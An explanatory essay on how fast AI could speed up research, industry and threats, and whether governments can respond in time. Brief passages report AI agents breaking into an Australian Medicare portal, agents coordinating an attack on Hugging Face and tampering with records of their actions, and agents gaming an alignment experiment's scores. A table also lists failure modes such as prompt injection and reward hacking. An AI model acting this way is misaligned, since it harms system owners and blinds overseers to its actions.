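If the stages follow one another, the total time is

T = d₁/s₁ + d₂/s₂ + d₃/s₃ + …

where d is how long a stage takes at today's pace and s is how many times faster it becomes.

Take a path of ten years, with six years of thinking and four of physical work such as experiments and construction. If AI makes the thinking ten times faster and the physical work 1.5 times faster, the path takes

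6/10 + 4/1.5 = 0.6 + 2.7 ≈ 3.3 years

| Speed-up of thinking | Speed-up of physical work | Total years |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 10 |
| 10 times | 1.5 times | 3.3 |
| 20 times | 1.5 times | 3.0 |
| Unlimited | 1.5 times | 2.7 |
| 10 times | 3 times | 1.9 |

Once thinking is ten times faster, making it infinitely fast saves only another seven months. Doubling the speed of the physical work saves sixteen.

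The date when the acceleration starts also matters, as it did for the cure that was twenty years away. Suppose it starts in five years, when people have already done half of each kind of work. The other half then takes 1.6 years instead of five, so the outcome arrives after 6.6 years, three quarters of which pass at today's pace. Starting the acceleration a year earlier would bring the outcome forward by eight months, compared with less than four months for unlimited thinking speed.

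The formula overestimates the time needed if stages can overlap, such as when a company builds a factory while still testing the product. It also treats the amount of physical work as fixed, although better thinking might reduce it. If the four physical years consist of two equally long rounds of experiments, and better analysis lets researchers predict that the first will fail, skipping it saves as much time as doubling the speed of both.

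### Trials, permits and construction

Some experiments take as long as the process they study. To find out whether a drug makes mice live longer, researchers have to wait for the mice to die, which takes two or three years.

Tests on people are usually slower. DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen (2016), in *Innovation in the Pharmaceutical Industry*, found that new drugs took about eight years on average to go from the first human test to approval. The Covid-19 vaccines were much quicker. Moderna settled on its design in January 2020, within days of the publication of the virus's genome, so even instant design would have saved only a few days. The first volunteer received a dose in March, and American regulators authorised the vaccine in December.

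The testing was quick because companies overlapped the phases, governments paid for manufacturing before the results were in, and so many people were catching the virus that the trials soon had enough cases to compare. Money and urgency can therefore shorten testing, which faster thinking barely affects, though they would help less with a disease that takes ten years to develop.

Construction times vary a lot from place to place. Tesla's Shanghai factory went from groundbreaking to its first trial cars in eight months, while similar projects in most Western countries take two years or more. Physics is the same in both places, so much of the difference must come from permits, labour and the way people organise the work. John VerWey (2021), in *No Permits, No Fabs*, found that chip factories built in the United States in the 2010s took about two and a half years on average, compared with under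 two in the 1990s. The two newest reactors at the Vogtle nuclear plant in Georgia each took about ten years from the first concrete to commercial operation.

Getting permission for a project can take longer than building it. According to the White House's Council on Environmental Quality, between 2010 and 2018 American federal agencies took four and a half years on average to finish an environmental impact statement. AI could write much of such a document in a day, but it couldn't by itself shorten a public comment period or a court case. People set those timetables, and they could decide to change them.

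### How fast robots could multiply

Capable robots could relieve a shortage of builders and factory workers, but people would have to manufacture the robots first. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate how long this would take if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. They assume that ordinary people still run the factories and that robots don't yet build many other robots. Production in 2025 was roughly as follows:

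| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

The figure for humanoids is a poor guide to the future. Such a small number is easy to double, and most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing because the robots can't yet do much useful work.

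Wars show how much a sudden rise in demand can speed up manufacturing. American fighter plane production grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War boom and 2.8-fold a year during it. Soviet tank production grew 1.3-fold a year before the boom and 1.9-fold a year during it. Denain and Rivière find that the yearly growth factor rose 1.4- to 2.2-fold in the cases they consider most comparable. Their examples also include a larger increase for American synthetic rubber and a smaller one for the small drones used in Ukraine. Applying the 1.4 to 2.2 range to four-legged robots cuts the doubling time from ten months to between five and eight. That is a speed-up of 1.25 to 2 times, so the 1.5 in the worked example is a reasonable guess for this kind of work.

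New factories would take six to nine months to build in China with unlimited funding. American companies could convert car plants in six to ten months. After that, the scarcest parts would be precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. A humanoid needs about six of one type, and the world makes about three million of those a year, enough for at most 500,000 humanoids if nobody else bought any. Manufacturers could expand production, since reducers are much easier to make than computer chips.

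If demand arrived at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. A rate of 5 to 10 million is plausible, and anything above 15 million would need unusual luck.

Even 10 million robots a year is few compared with the billions of people who do physical work. If one robot working around the clock replaced three people, replacing a billion workers would take about 330 million robots, or 33 years of production at 10 million a year. If production instead doubled every year from that level, it would take just over five years. The timing therefore depends mostly on whether production keeps growing after the first few years, when robots could start to build the factories themselves.

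### How fast an automated economy could double

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) considers that later period. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost. Binder argues that such AI could also control robots, and asks how quickly an economy without human workers could copy itself using existing technology.

Factories need steel, steelworks need electricity, and power stations need machinery, but the simple model of machines that build machines treats them all as alike. Binder uses the US government's 2017 input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, along with figures for each industry's equipment and buildings. Binder then applies a method devised by John von Neumann to find the mix of industries that can all grow together at the fastest rate. At that rate, physical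 output could double roughly every year. With construction delays included, it still doubles in well under two years. Replacing fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants makes the doubling time closer to two years than one.

Binder's estimate is for physical output rather than its dollar value, because prices would change drastically. It also assumes that people reinvest as much as they can, whereas today they consume about four fifths of what they produce. If they reinvested half, output would double every 20 months. Changes to production methods could make growth even faster, and Binder's more technical *The AI industrial explosion part 3* puts the shortest doubling time at four to eight months.

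These rates apply to an economy that already consists mostly of robots, mines, power stations and machine shops. Growth would be slower starting from today's economy. In Binder's simulation of the transition, overall production takes several years to double. Electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again. Physical goods would at first become more expensive because investors would outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers.

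A commenter on *The AI industrial explosion part 1* suggests that advanced chips might be the main bottleneck, because doubling their production every year would be hard with current technology. Binder finds that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would barely change the long-run growth rate, but that doesn't resolve concerns about how long the first new chip factories would take to build.

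The calculation also assumes that AI can do all the work and that people let it. According to a comment posted with Moorhouse (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, the analysis shows that an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. Binder expects governments to slow the explosion but not stop it, because any country that allowed the robots would soon be much richer than its neighbours.

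### How many firms use AI

AI can't speed up a firm that doesn't use it. Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks a large sample of employers whether they used AI in any part of the business in the previous two weeks. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultancy's compilation of the survey, gives these results for all industries:

| Two weeks ending | Employers using AI |
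|---|---|
| 16 November 2025 | 17.3% |
| 19 April 2026 | 19.8% |
| 26 July 2026 | 21.8% |
| 4 October 2026 | 24.6% |
| 1 November 2026 (new wording) | 25.0% |

Adoption rose by about half a percentage point a month until mid-April, then by nearly 0.9 points a month until October. At the faster pace, half of American employers would be using AI by early 2029. Firms have predicted their own adoption fairly well so far. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025 and that firms expected the share to reach 22% within six months, which is about what happened.

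Comparisons over longer periods need care because the Census Bureau has changed its question twice. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) explains that until November 2025 the question covered only AI used "in producing goods or services". Among firms with at least 250 employees, about 12% said yes to that version in September 2025, and about 30% said yes to the broader version by February 2026. The change in wording probably caused most of that increase. In October 2026 the Bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", following an executive order.

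A count of firms also gives a corner shop the same weight as a bank. Weighted by employment, the share of firms using AI at the end of 2025 was 32% instead of 18%. Surveys of individuals give even higher figures. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) cites a November 2025 survey in which about 41% of people used generative AI for work.

Among firms that use AI, 57% apply it in three or fewer parts of the business, most often sales and marketing, and only 2% report that it has reduced employment. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms used AI. But the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten said that it had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years. They expected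 it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three.

### More code than finished software

Software developers have adopted AI earlier and more fully than almost anyone, so they offer the best evidence of what happens after adoption. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who took up an AI tool with someone who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. Here is how much each measure rose for developers who had adopted autocomplete, then agents that work alongside them, then agents that work alone:

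| Measure | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Saved sets of changes ("commits") | 2.8 |
| Changes submitted for review | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Released versions of software | 1.3 |

The gains shrink at every step towards a finished product. Under the sum-of-stages formula, if coding took 23% of the time behind each release, eliminating that time would make releases 1.3 times as frequent. Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which people still have to review, combine and release what AI writes. In their model, the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and this human effort is 0.25, so extra code does very little to make up for a shortage of reviewers.

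They also looked at four large marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps had risen since mid-2025, but use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to discover them. Neither the marketplace data nor the GitHub data cover most of the software that companies write for their own use, so they may miss some of the benefit.

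This is weaker evidence than a randomised trial because the developers chose to adopt the tools, but the researchers found no such effects when they applied the same method to coding tools without AI. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), published in *Science*, reports much smaller effects. It estimates that AI was writing 29% of Python functions in the United States and had raised code contributions by 3.6%, with no significant benefit for developers early in their careers.

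Productivity across the whole economy has not changed unusually either. Output per hour in American businesses outside farming was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year before, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) gives the much higher annualised rate for that quarter alone, but quarterly rates vary widely and these figures are preliminary. Productivity has grown by 2.2% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019. This improvement is real, but it began three years before ChatGPT came out, and growth over the latest year was no higher than the average since late 2019.

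If the executives are right, AI will add about half a percentage point a year at their firms. An effect that small would be hard to detect in such noisy data, so the figures can't show that AI has had no effect. They do rule out anything close to explosive growth so far.

### Whether slow adoption keeps the pace ordinary

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI's largest effects to take decades. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which they also call "normal" despite their large effects. Their argument separates several stages, which Narayanan describes in slides of the same title. Researchers first invent a method, such as large language models, and companies then turn it into products, such as a code editor. Individuals and firms start to use the products, and finally people adapt their habits and organisations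 to them. Faster AI research directly speeds up the first stage, but the last depends on how quickly people and institutions change.

The evidence from software fits this view well. AI writes code extremely quickly, but the amount of finished software has grown much less than the amount of code, and people don't seem to be using more software. Ordinary firms are adopting AI faster than they were a year ago, but still gradually.

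Binder replies that AI able to do a whole job would spread differently from earlier technologies. A factory owner who replaced a steam engine with electric motors had to rearrange the building to get the full benefit. Hiring another skilled worker requires much less change, and an AI worker might fit into a firm in the same way. Binder adds that generative AI has already spread faster than the personal computer or the internet did. If established firms adapt slowly, new firms staffed mostly by AI could take their customers.

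This reply is plausible for work done entirely on a computer. It is weaker for a hospital or an electricity grid, where a new firm needs licences, buildings and other people's trust before it can compete. It also depends on AI that can do the whole job, including the reviewing and releasing that people do now. The GitHub study offers some support. Autocomplete raised releases by 10%, and agents that work alongside the developer raised them by a further 20%, so better tools have slightly reduced how much human work limits releases.

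Slow adoption today is good evidence about AI that helps workers, but not about AI that replaces them. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical response to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that the effects may be gradual at first, but denies that this makes AI like past technologies. The two sides could agree about the next few years and still disagree about what comes after.

### What the forecasts put dates on

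Forecasts of advanced AI differ by decades, partly because they concern different events.

| Forecast | What has to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* scenario | AI takes over AI research | 2027 |
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | One system passes a set of language, exam and video-game tests | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | One system passes harder tests, including assembling a model car | October 2032 |
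| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AI outdoes a top professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | 2050 |

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, builds the feedback loop into its forecasts, with AI that speeds up coding and then the rest of AI research. The 2027 date comes from one scenario the group thought plausible, so it isn't comparable with the medians in the other rows. Metaculus, a website where anyone can make predictions, combined the estimates of about 1,800 people for the first of its two questions and 1,900 for the second, as of July 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts and superforecasters in April and May. Neither Metaculus nor the institute tells forecasters what to assume about feedback. Some forecasters may expect an intelligence explosion and others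 none, and a median doesn't show that difference.

The Institute sets the highest standard for office work, since AI has to beat the 90th-percentile professional in every such occupation. Metaculus's harder question sets a lower standard for office work but requires some physical skill. The Institute's dates apply only if AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considers 80% likely. The experts therefore give roughly a 40% chance (half of 80%) of AGI by 2050, and their overall median would be later. The Institute says recent test results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

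A simple projection shows how much the assumption about feedback could matter in the near term. The best time horizon METR had measured by early 2026 was at least 16 hours. Seven doublings would raise it to about 2,000 hours, or a working year. At a steady four months per doubling, close to the AI Futures Project's estimate, this takes 28 months. If feedback makes each doubling 10% shorter than the last, it takes 21 months. The gap between Metaculus and the Institute's experts is much larger, at nearly two decades, so it must come mostly from other disagreements, including what counts as general AI.

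None of these events is itself a transformative outcome. If Binder's estimate for building power stations is right, electricity generation would double about four years after the arrival of AI that could do all human work. That would be around 2036 if the AI arrived in 2032, and around 2054 if it arrived in 2050.

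## Whether faster progress leaves less time to respond

Even a government that knew when AI would be able to do all human work wouldn't know how much time it would have to deal with each problem along the way. That depends on how quickly the problems arrive once progress speeds up, and on whether the people who have to solve them can speed up too.

### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that once AI can do researchers' work, the world will probably make a hundred years' worth of technological progress in less than ten. They base this on estimates that human research effort grows by about 4% a year, while the amount of research AI systems could do grows about 25-fold. AI's capacity grows this fast because each year companies have 2.5 times as much computing power to run these systems, and each unit of computing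 power does about ten times as much work. This growth hardly affects total research effort while AI's share is small, but once AI does as much research as people do, the total grows at nearly AI's rate.

To turn research effort into progress, they use the ideas equation with λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4. With human research effort growing by 4% a year, technology improves by λn/β, or 1.25% a year. For technology to improve ten times as fast, research effort first has to jump by a factor of

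10^(1/0.75) ≈ 21.5

because some of the extra researchers duplicate each other's work. After that, effort has to grow by 40% a year instead of 4%, since ideas get harder to find ten times as quickly. Over the whole decade, research effort has to rise by a factor of about

21.5 × 1.4¹⁰ ≈ 620

If effort grew smoothly, without the initial jump, it would have to double every year and so rise about a thousandfold.

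Their conservative scenario goes well beyond that. They assume that a shortage of electric power stops training runs from getting larger, and that AI research doesn't speed itself up. Research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade, which gives more than 300 years' worth of progress. The argument therefore doesn't depend on a self-sustaining acceleration in software, which they give a roughly even chance.

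The weak point is their allowance for experiments and equipment. They raise the required increase in research effort from a thousandfold to ten-thousandfold, which assumes that enough extra thinking can make up for slow experiments. In a footnote they try a less favourable equation, suggested by Phil Trammell, in which each tenfold increase in research effort adds only a fixed amount to the rate of progress. Ten million times the effort then makes progress about 13 times as fast, and they concede that the case is no longer clear. Progress reaches that speed only at the end of the decade. If effort rises steadily until then, progress averages about seven times its original pace, so the decade brings about 70 years' worth of progress, or less if ideas also get harder to find.

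The estimate is an average across all fields, but the number of new dangers people would face depends on which fields sped up. A hundred years of progress in pure mathematics, for example, wouldn't bring a hundred years' worth of new weapons.

### The last century at ten times the speed

To show what such a decade might be like, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine all the discoveries and inventions made between 1925 and 2025 arriving in the ten years after 1925. Astronauts walk on the Moon in mid-1929. The first atomic test comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Second World War lasts about seven months, and thirty colonies become independent and write constitutions within a year. The Cuban missile crisis is over in 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations,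 later wrote that if they had needed to decide within 24 hours, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

MacAskill and Moorhouse claim that technology would speed up while human deliberation and institutions mostly would not. If people also thought, met and voted ten times as fast, the same events would just happen sooner. They illustrate the mismatch with another version of the thought experiment, in which the century takes its usual hundred years but everybody is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

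That version fits their argument better, because the compressed century, though a vivid picture of the pace, speeds up some of the things they expect to stay slow. If institutions don't speed up, thirty countries can't write constitutions in a year, and armies can't fight a world war in seven months.

The Covid-19 pandemic provides a small example of a fixed timetable. American regulators held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because they must give at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings. Better vaccine design would not have shortened that notice period.

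MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that people would make worse decisions if they had less time for each one. They don't argue that fast progress is worse than slow progress. The twentieth century left the world richer and healthier despite its disasters.

### When a response arrives in time

Response time is the calendar time from the first usable warning of a problem to a working remedy. Let R be the response time at today's pace, and let T be the time from the same warning until the threat arrives, also at today's pace. If progress becomes m times as fast and the response becomes s times as fast, the remedy arrives in time if

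R/s ≤ T/m

or, put another way, if s is at least m × R/T.

Suppose a threat is 24 months away and the response takes 18, which leaves six months to spare. If progress runs four times as fast, the threat arrives after six months, so the response has to run three times as fast to be ready in time. A threefold speedup is enough only because there were six months to spare. Otherwise, the response would have to speed up as much as progress does.

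Some parts of a response may have a fixed length, such as a public consultation. The last column of the table assumes that two of the 18 months can't get any shorter:

| Speed of progress | Months until the threat arrives | Speed-up needed if the whole response can accelerate | Speed-up needed in the other 16 months if two are fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's pace | 24 | none | none |
| 2 times | 12 | 1.5 times | 1.6 times |
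| 4 times | 6 | 3 times | 4 times |
| 10 times | 2.4 | 7.5 times | 40 times |
| 20 times | 1.2 | 15 times | impossible |

A two-month consultation causes little difficulty when progress doubles in speed, but it becomes the main obstacle to responding in time when progress is ten or twenty times as fast.

The m in the formula is the average pace until the threat arrives, which is hard to judge while the pace is still rising. In the timeline based on Chan and colleagues' figures, AI software makes 38 months' worth of progress in 15 months. Halfway through those 15 months, it has made only about ten months' worth and is improving 1.8 times as fast as at the start. Someone who assumed that pace would continue would expect the other 28 months' worth to take more than 15 months, but it takes seven and a half. At the halfway point, people might not yet be sure that progress was accelerating, as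 the calculations on late detection showed.

The formula also covers only one threat at a time. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect many in quick succession, including new weapons, AI systems that make dictatorships more stable, rival claims to resources in space, and disputes over whether AI systems deserve rights. Suppose one large new problem arrives each year, and a parliament can deal with one a year. If progress becomes four times as fast and parliament works at the same speed, four problems arrive each year, and 15 are unresolved after five years.

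### How long real responses have taken

The European Commission proposed the European Union's AI Act in April 2021. The proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models like those behind ChatGPT, which came out in November 2022. Legislators added such rules during the negotiations, and the Act became law in 2024. The Commission gained the power to enforce the general-purpose model rules in August 2026, more than five years after the proposal and 44 months after ChatGPT's release. Duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to start in August 2026 and August 2027, but the EU postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028.

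If AI had progressed four times as fast from April 2021, the models of August 2026 would have appeared in August 2022. By then, neither the European Parliament nor the national governments had agreed on a negotiating position.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to the EU. The Act covers many risks, and companies can start to comply before a deadline. Legislators also chose long waiting periods on purpose, and could choose shorter ones in an emergency. But the postponement shows that a response can be delayed even while the technology is advancing faster.

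A much smaller case has more exact dates. On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked it to research public spending on medicine as part of an internal test. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses documents that the government gave to parliament to trace what happened next. It was already 19 June in Australia, where the table's dates apply:

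| Event | Date | Days since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| The agent enters the portal | 19 June | |
| OpenAI has recorded the incident | by 12 August | up to 54 |
| OpenAI emails the agency that runs Medicare | 10 September | at least 29 |
| The agency's staff see the email | 11 September | 1.5 |
| The agency takes the portal offline | 15 September | 4 |
| The prime minister's office learns of the incident | 19 September | 4 |

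OpenAI found the break-in while reviewing billions of past runs of its agents. It attributed its delay in emailing the government to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that the email went to a public address for security tips that staff checked only once a day. The government's own systems had missed the break-in, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told reporters that an investigation would look into why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

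The portal stayed open for 88 days after the break-in, and about 83 of those days (94%) had passed before the agency received the email. The agency then took five and a half days to close the portal. Very little of the delay came from work that had to be slow, so much of it should be avoidable. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and officials classed the incident as low-impact. They might have moved faster if the harm had been obvious.

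If AI were progressing ten times as fast, the 88 days between the break-in and the closure of the portal would bring as much progress as about two years and five months do now. Investigators would be studying an old agent while far more capable ones were already running. The legal response is slower still, since the government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

### Where threats and remedies speed up together

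Chan and colleagues expect the outcome to depend on how much of a remedy is carried out on computers. In computer security, AI can speed up both attack and defence, so s may rise along with m. They add that human procedures could still slow the defenders.

Suppose attackers need 30 days to learn how to exploit a new flaw. The software's maker needs ten days to write a repair, and its customers need 15 more to install it, so they finish with five days to spare. If AI makes the attackers and the repair-writers ten times as fast but customers install repairs at the old speed, the attackers are ready after three days and the customers aren't protected until day 16. The Medicare case involved a similar human delay. The agent broke in overnight, and then nobody read the warning for a day and a half.

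The mismatch is larger in biology, where testing and manufacturing a vaccine take far longer than designing it. AI could let somebody design a dangerous virus sooner, leaving people fewer years to build vaccine factories and stockpile protective equipment, though it wouldn't make a given virus spread any faster. The order of discoveries matters too. Chan and colleagues warn that models able to help make biological weapons might arrive before adequate safeguards against their misuse.

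Some threats, like vaccines, take time to produce because they have to be manufactured. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry about two such threats, armies of insect-sized drones and much larger nuclear arsenals. Until robots could build factories quickly, other countries would have some time to notice and react. Under the formula, the most dangerous cases are those in which a few people can cause harm with little more than a computer, while the defence requires millions of people to act.

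Rivals would also have less time to respond to each other. At today's pace, a country or company six months ahead in AI has a modest lead. If everyone progressed ten times as fast and the gap remained six months, the lead would equal five years of progress at today's pace. Chan and colleagues think a state might turn a modest military lead into a decisive one this way, and that rivals who expected this might threaten or attack first. They also note that the technology could spread quickly to others, which would help preserve the balance. The six-month gap would shrink if followers could also copy advances faster.

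Faster progress could make people slower to notice that something has gone wrong. If AI systems do most of AI research, people have fewer chances to spot a fault and gradually lose the expertise to recognise one. Chan and colleagues report that recent models have become harder to oversee. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had assigned to work separately on security tests coordinated an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some also tried to tamper with the records of their actions. If they had succeeded, a later review of those records might have found nothing wrong.

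### Older ideas about late control

The British scholar David Collingridge described a version of this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but can't foresee its harmful effects. By the time the effects are clear, so much else depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples is an early British royal commission on the motor car, which thought the worst problem would be dust from unsurfaced roads.

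After people recognise a technology's harms and before it becomes too entrenched to change, there is a period when they know what to fix and can still fix it without great difficulty. Faster progress would shorten that period if people also came to depend on new systems faster. So far, their dependence has grown much more slowly than AI research has advanced. Because ordinary firms adopt AI gradually, governments have time to correct harms that come from widespread use, such as biased hiring software. Gradual adoption doesn't protect against an attacker, who can do damage with a new system on the day it comes out.

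The sociologist Hartmut Rosa argues in *Social Acceleration*, first published in German in 2005, that faster technology, faster social change and a faster pace of daily life drive one another. Some parts of society can't speed up as much as others, so they fall behind. His main example is democratic politics, because people need time to form opinions, argue and reach a compromise, and they need more of it when they have less in common. Meanwhile, past experience remains a reliable guide for less time.

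Rosa's account is an interpretation of modern history and doesn't include a value for s, but it does suggest a problem that the formula leaves out. When parliaments are too slow, decisions tend to move to courts, executives and companies, which can act sooner. A government could therefore meet the deadline by giving up much of the deliberation that made it democratic. The EU's five years, for example, included consultation and debate that a decree would not have involved.

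### Reasons there might be enough time

AI could speed up the response as well as the threat. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that people should leave many problems to later, more capable AI. Searching for a drug by hand, for instance, makes little sense if AI will soon search far faster. Waiting doesn't work if the threat arrives before AI can counter it, or if the people behind the threat control the AI, as a group would if it had used AI to seize a country.

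It also fails when the remedy is an agreement. The United States and China might both promise today that whichever gets ahead will respect the other's sovereignty and share the gains, because neither knows who will win. Once one has won, it has little reason to promise anything, so the agreement has to be made well before the threat arrives. AI could draft the treaty in minutes, but it might not make the two governments trust each other any sooner.

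Warnings may come earlier than they do in the examples. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could surpass people in narrow areas, such as mathematics or computer security, long before it surpasses them in general. People would then see some of the dangers on a small scale first. The Medicare break-in was arguably such a warning, since it apparently did little damage and led to a government taskforce and plans for a law. AI might also become better than people at forecasting.

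People could still respond to a threat in time if they were warned early enough. If progress were four times as fast and a response still took 18 months, the warning would have to come when the threat was at least 72 months away at today's pace. People would also have to act on it, and MacAskill and Moorhouse fear that a series of modest advances might never persuade enough people that something serious was happening. If governments respond only to dramatic warnings, they will start late.

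Chan and colleagues concede that progress might speed up much less outside computing. If m stayed close to 1 for many technologies, the time to respond to threats that depend on them would hardly change. This is a good reason to expect the least time to respond in computer security and the most in fields that depend on large physical projects.

Institutions have sometimes acted very fast. In 2008 the United States enacted a $700 billion bank rescue 13 days after the Treasury sent its proposal to Congress. In March 2020 the British government introduced the Coronavirus Act, which became law six days later. Both were at least a hundred times faster than the EU's AI Act, so a democracy can pass an important law in far less than five years.

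Both governments acted after the crisis had become obvious, when banks were failing or people were dying. Waiting that long would be too late if the first instance of a threat were a catastrophe. The governments also used familiar tools, such as lending money and closing public places, whereas there is still no agreed way to control an AI system more capable than its overseers. The British response also took longer than six days, because officials had drafted much of the law years earlier, after a 2016 exercise that simulated an influenza pandemic.

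## Speeding up the response or slowing down AI

Preparing early, as British officials did with their pandemic law, is probably the easiest way to gain time, but it only works for dangers that somebody has foreseen. People can also use AI to speed up the response, or slow AI down to give the response more time to work.

### Choosing which uses of AI come first

Companies mostly develop the uses of AI that they can sell. In *AI Tools for Existential Security*, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025) argue that people who worry about catastrophes should try to speed up the development of other uses. Some of these tools would help with forecasting and planning, such as an assistant that helps leaders understand a fast-moving crisis. Others would help rivals cooperate, for example by automating negotiations between AI companies or countries. A third group would target particular risks.

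The order in which tools arrive can matter more than the overall pace. Suppose AI that can help design a dangerous virus is 36 months away, and AI that can spot a new outbreak early is 42 months away. For six months, the world would face the dangerous tool without the outbreak detector. If all AI progress became twice as fast, the gap would shrink to three months, but the dangerous tool would still come first. Bringing only the outbreak detector forward by eight months would make it arrive two months before the dangerous tool.

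Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think there is meaningful room to speed up the response. For example, to turn a general-purpose model into a good outbreak detector, somebody has to collect the data, build tests that show whether it works, and persuade health agencies to use it. A small organisation could start on this before a large company found it profitable. The two also advise organisations that work on these risks to plan for a world in which cognitive work costs little, and to prepare to automate their own work.

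*Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) discusses the objection that speeding up any AI application might speed up AI in general. Useful products attract investment, for example. The risk seems greater for a research assistant, which AI companies could use themselves, than for an outbreak detector.

### An experiment in automated safety research

Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, is an obvious candidate for acceleration. In August 2026 Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, tested whether AI agents could do some of it. They chose ten failures for which public tests already existed:

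| Failure | What the model does wrong |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief |
| Jailbreaks | Obeys a harmful request in disguise |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in the data it processes |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage |
| Deception | States something it knows to be false when under pressure |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support |
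| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a flaw in how people measure success |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each time, an agent proposed a training method, wrote it up before seeing any result, trained a small open model for about half an hour on one chip, and received a score. The agents could read each other's results. The rules forbade copying a stronger model's behaviour, so any improvement had to come from the method.

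The score measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and perfect performance a method closed, using the geometric mean of three to five tests. The agents had to improve on every test, because a method that closed 64% of the gap on two tests and none on a third would score zero, even though its ordinary average would be 43%.

For all ten failures, the best-scoring method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers picked for further testing still helped on models up to 4.7 times as large.

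The researchers then compared the agents with 28 people who had worked in technical AI safety for at least a year. Each person spent up to eight hours, and together they contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea in all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic reports that for deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans closed 20%.

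Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest favored the agents. The agents tried roughly 150 methods per failure and saw a score after each one, while the humans submitted an idea and could not revise it. Picking the highest of 150 noisy scores also exaggerates how good the winner is. In three of the seven cases, no human idea both improved safety and passed the check for lost general ability, which suggests that the humans mainly lacked a chance to fix their first attempt. More surprisingly, the agents did no better when they started from a human idea than when they chose their own direction.

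Each agent used about $4 of AI an hour, so running five agents for 48 hours cost about $960, not counting the chips for training. That is less than the $1,200 the researchers paid one person for eight hours.

The methods that improved safety may also have made the models worse at following detailed instructions. Scores for this fell in all ten cases, by about 10 to 12 percentage points in half of them. The methods passed the check because it could only detect drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

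Chen and colleagues also found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In two thirds of these, the agent reran the same model to get a higher score by chance. None of the methods they report came from cheating, but they add that the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

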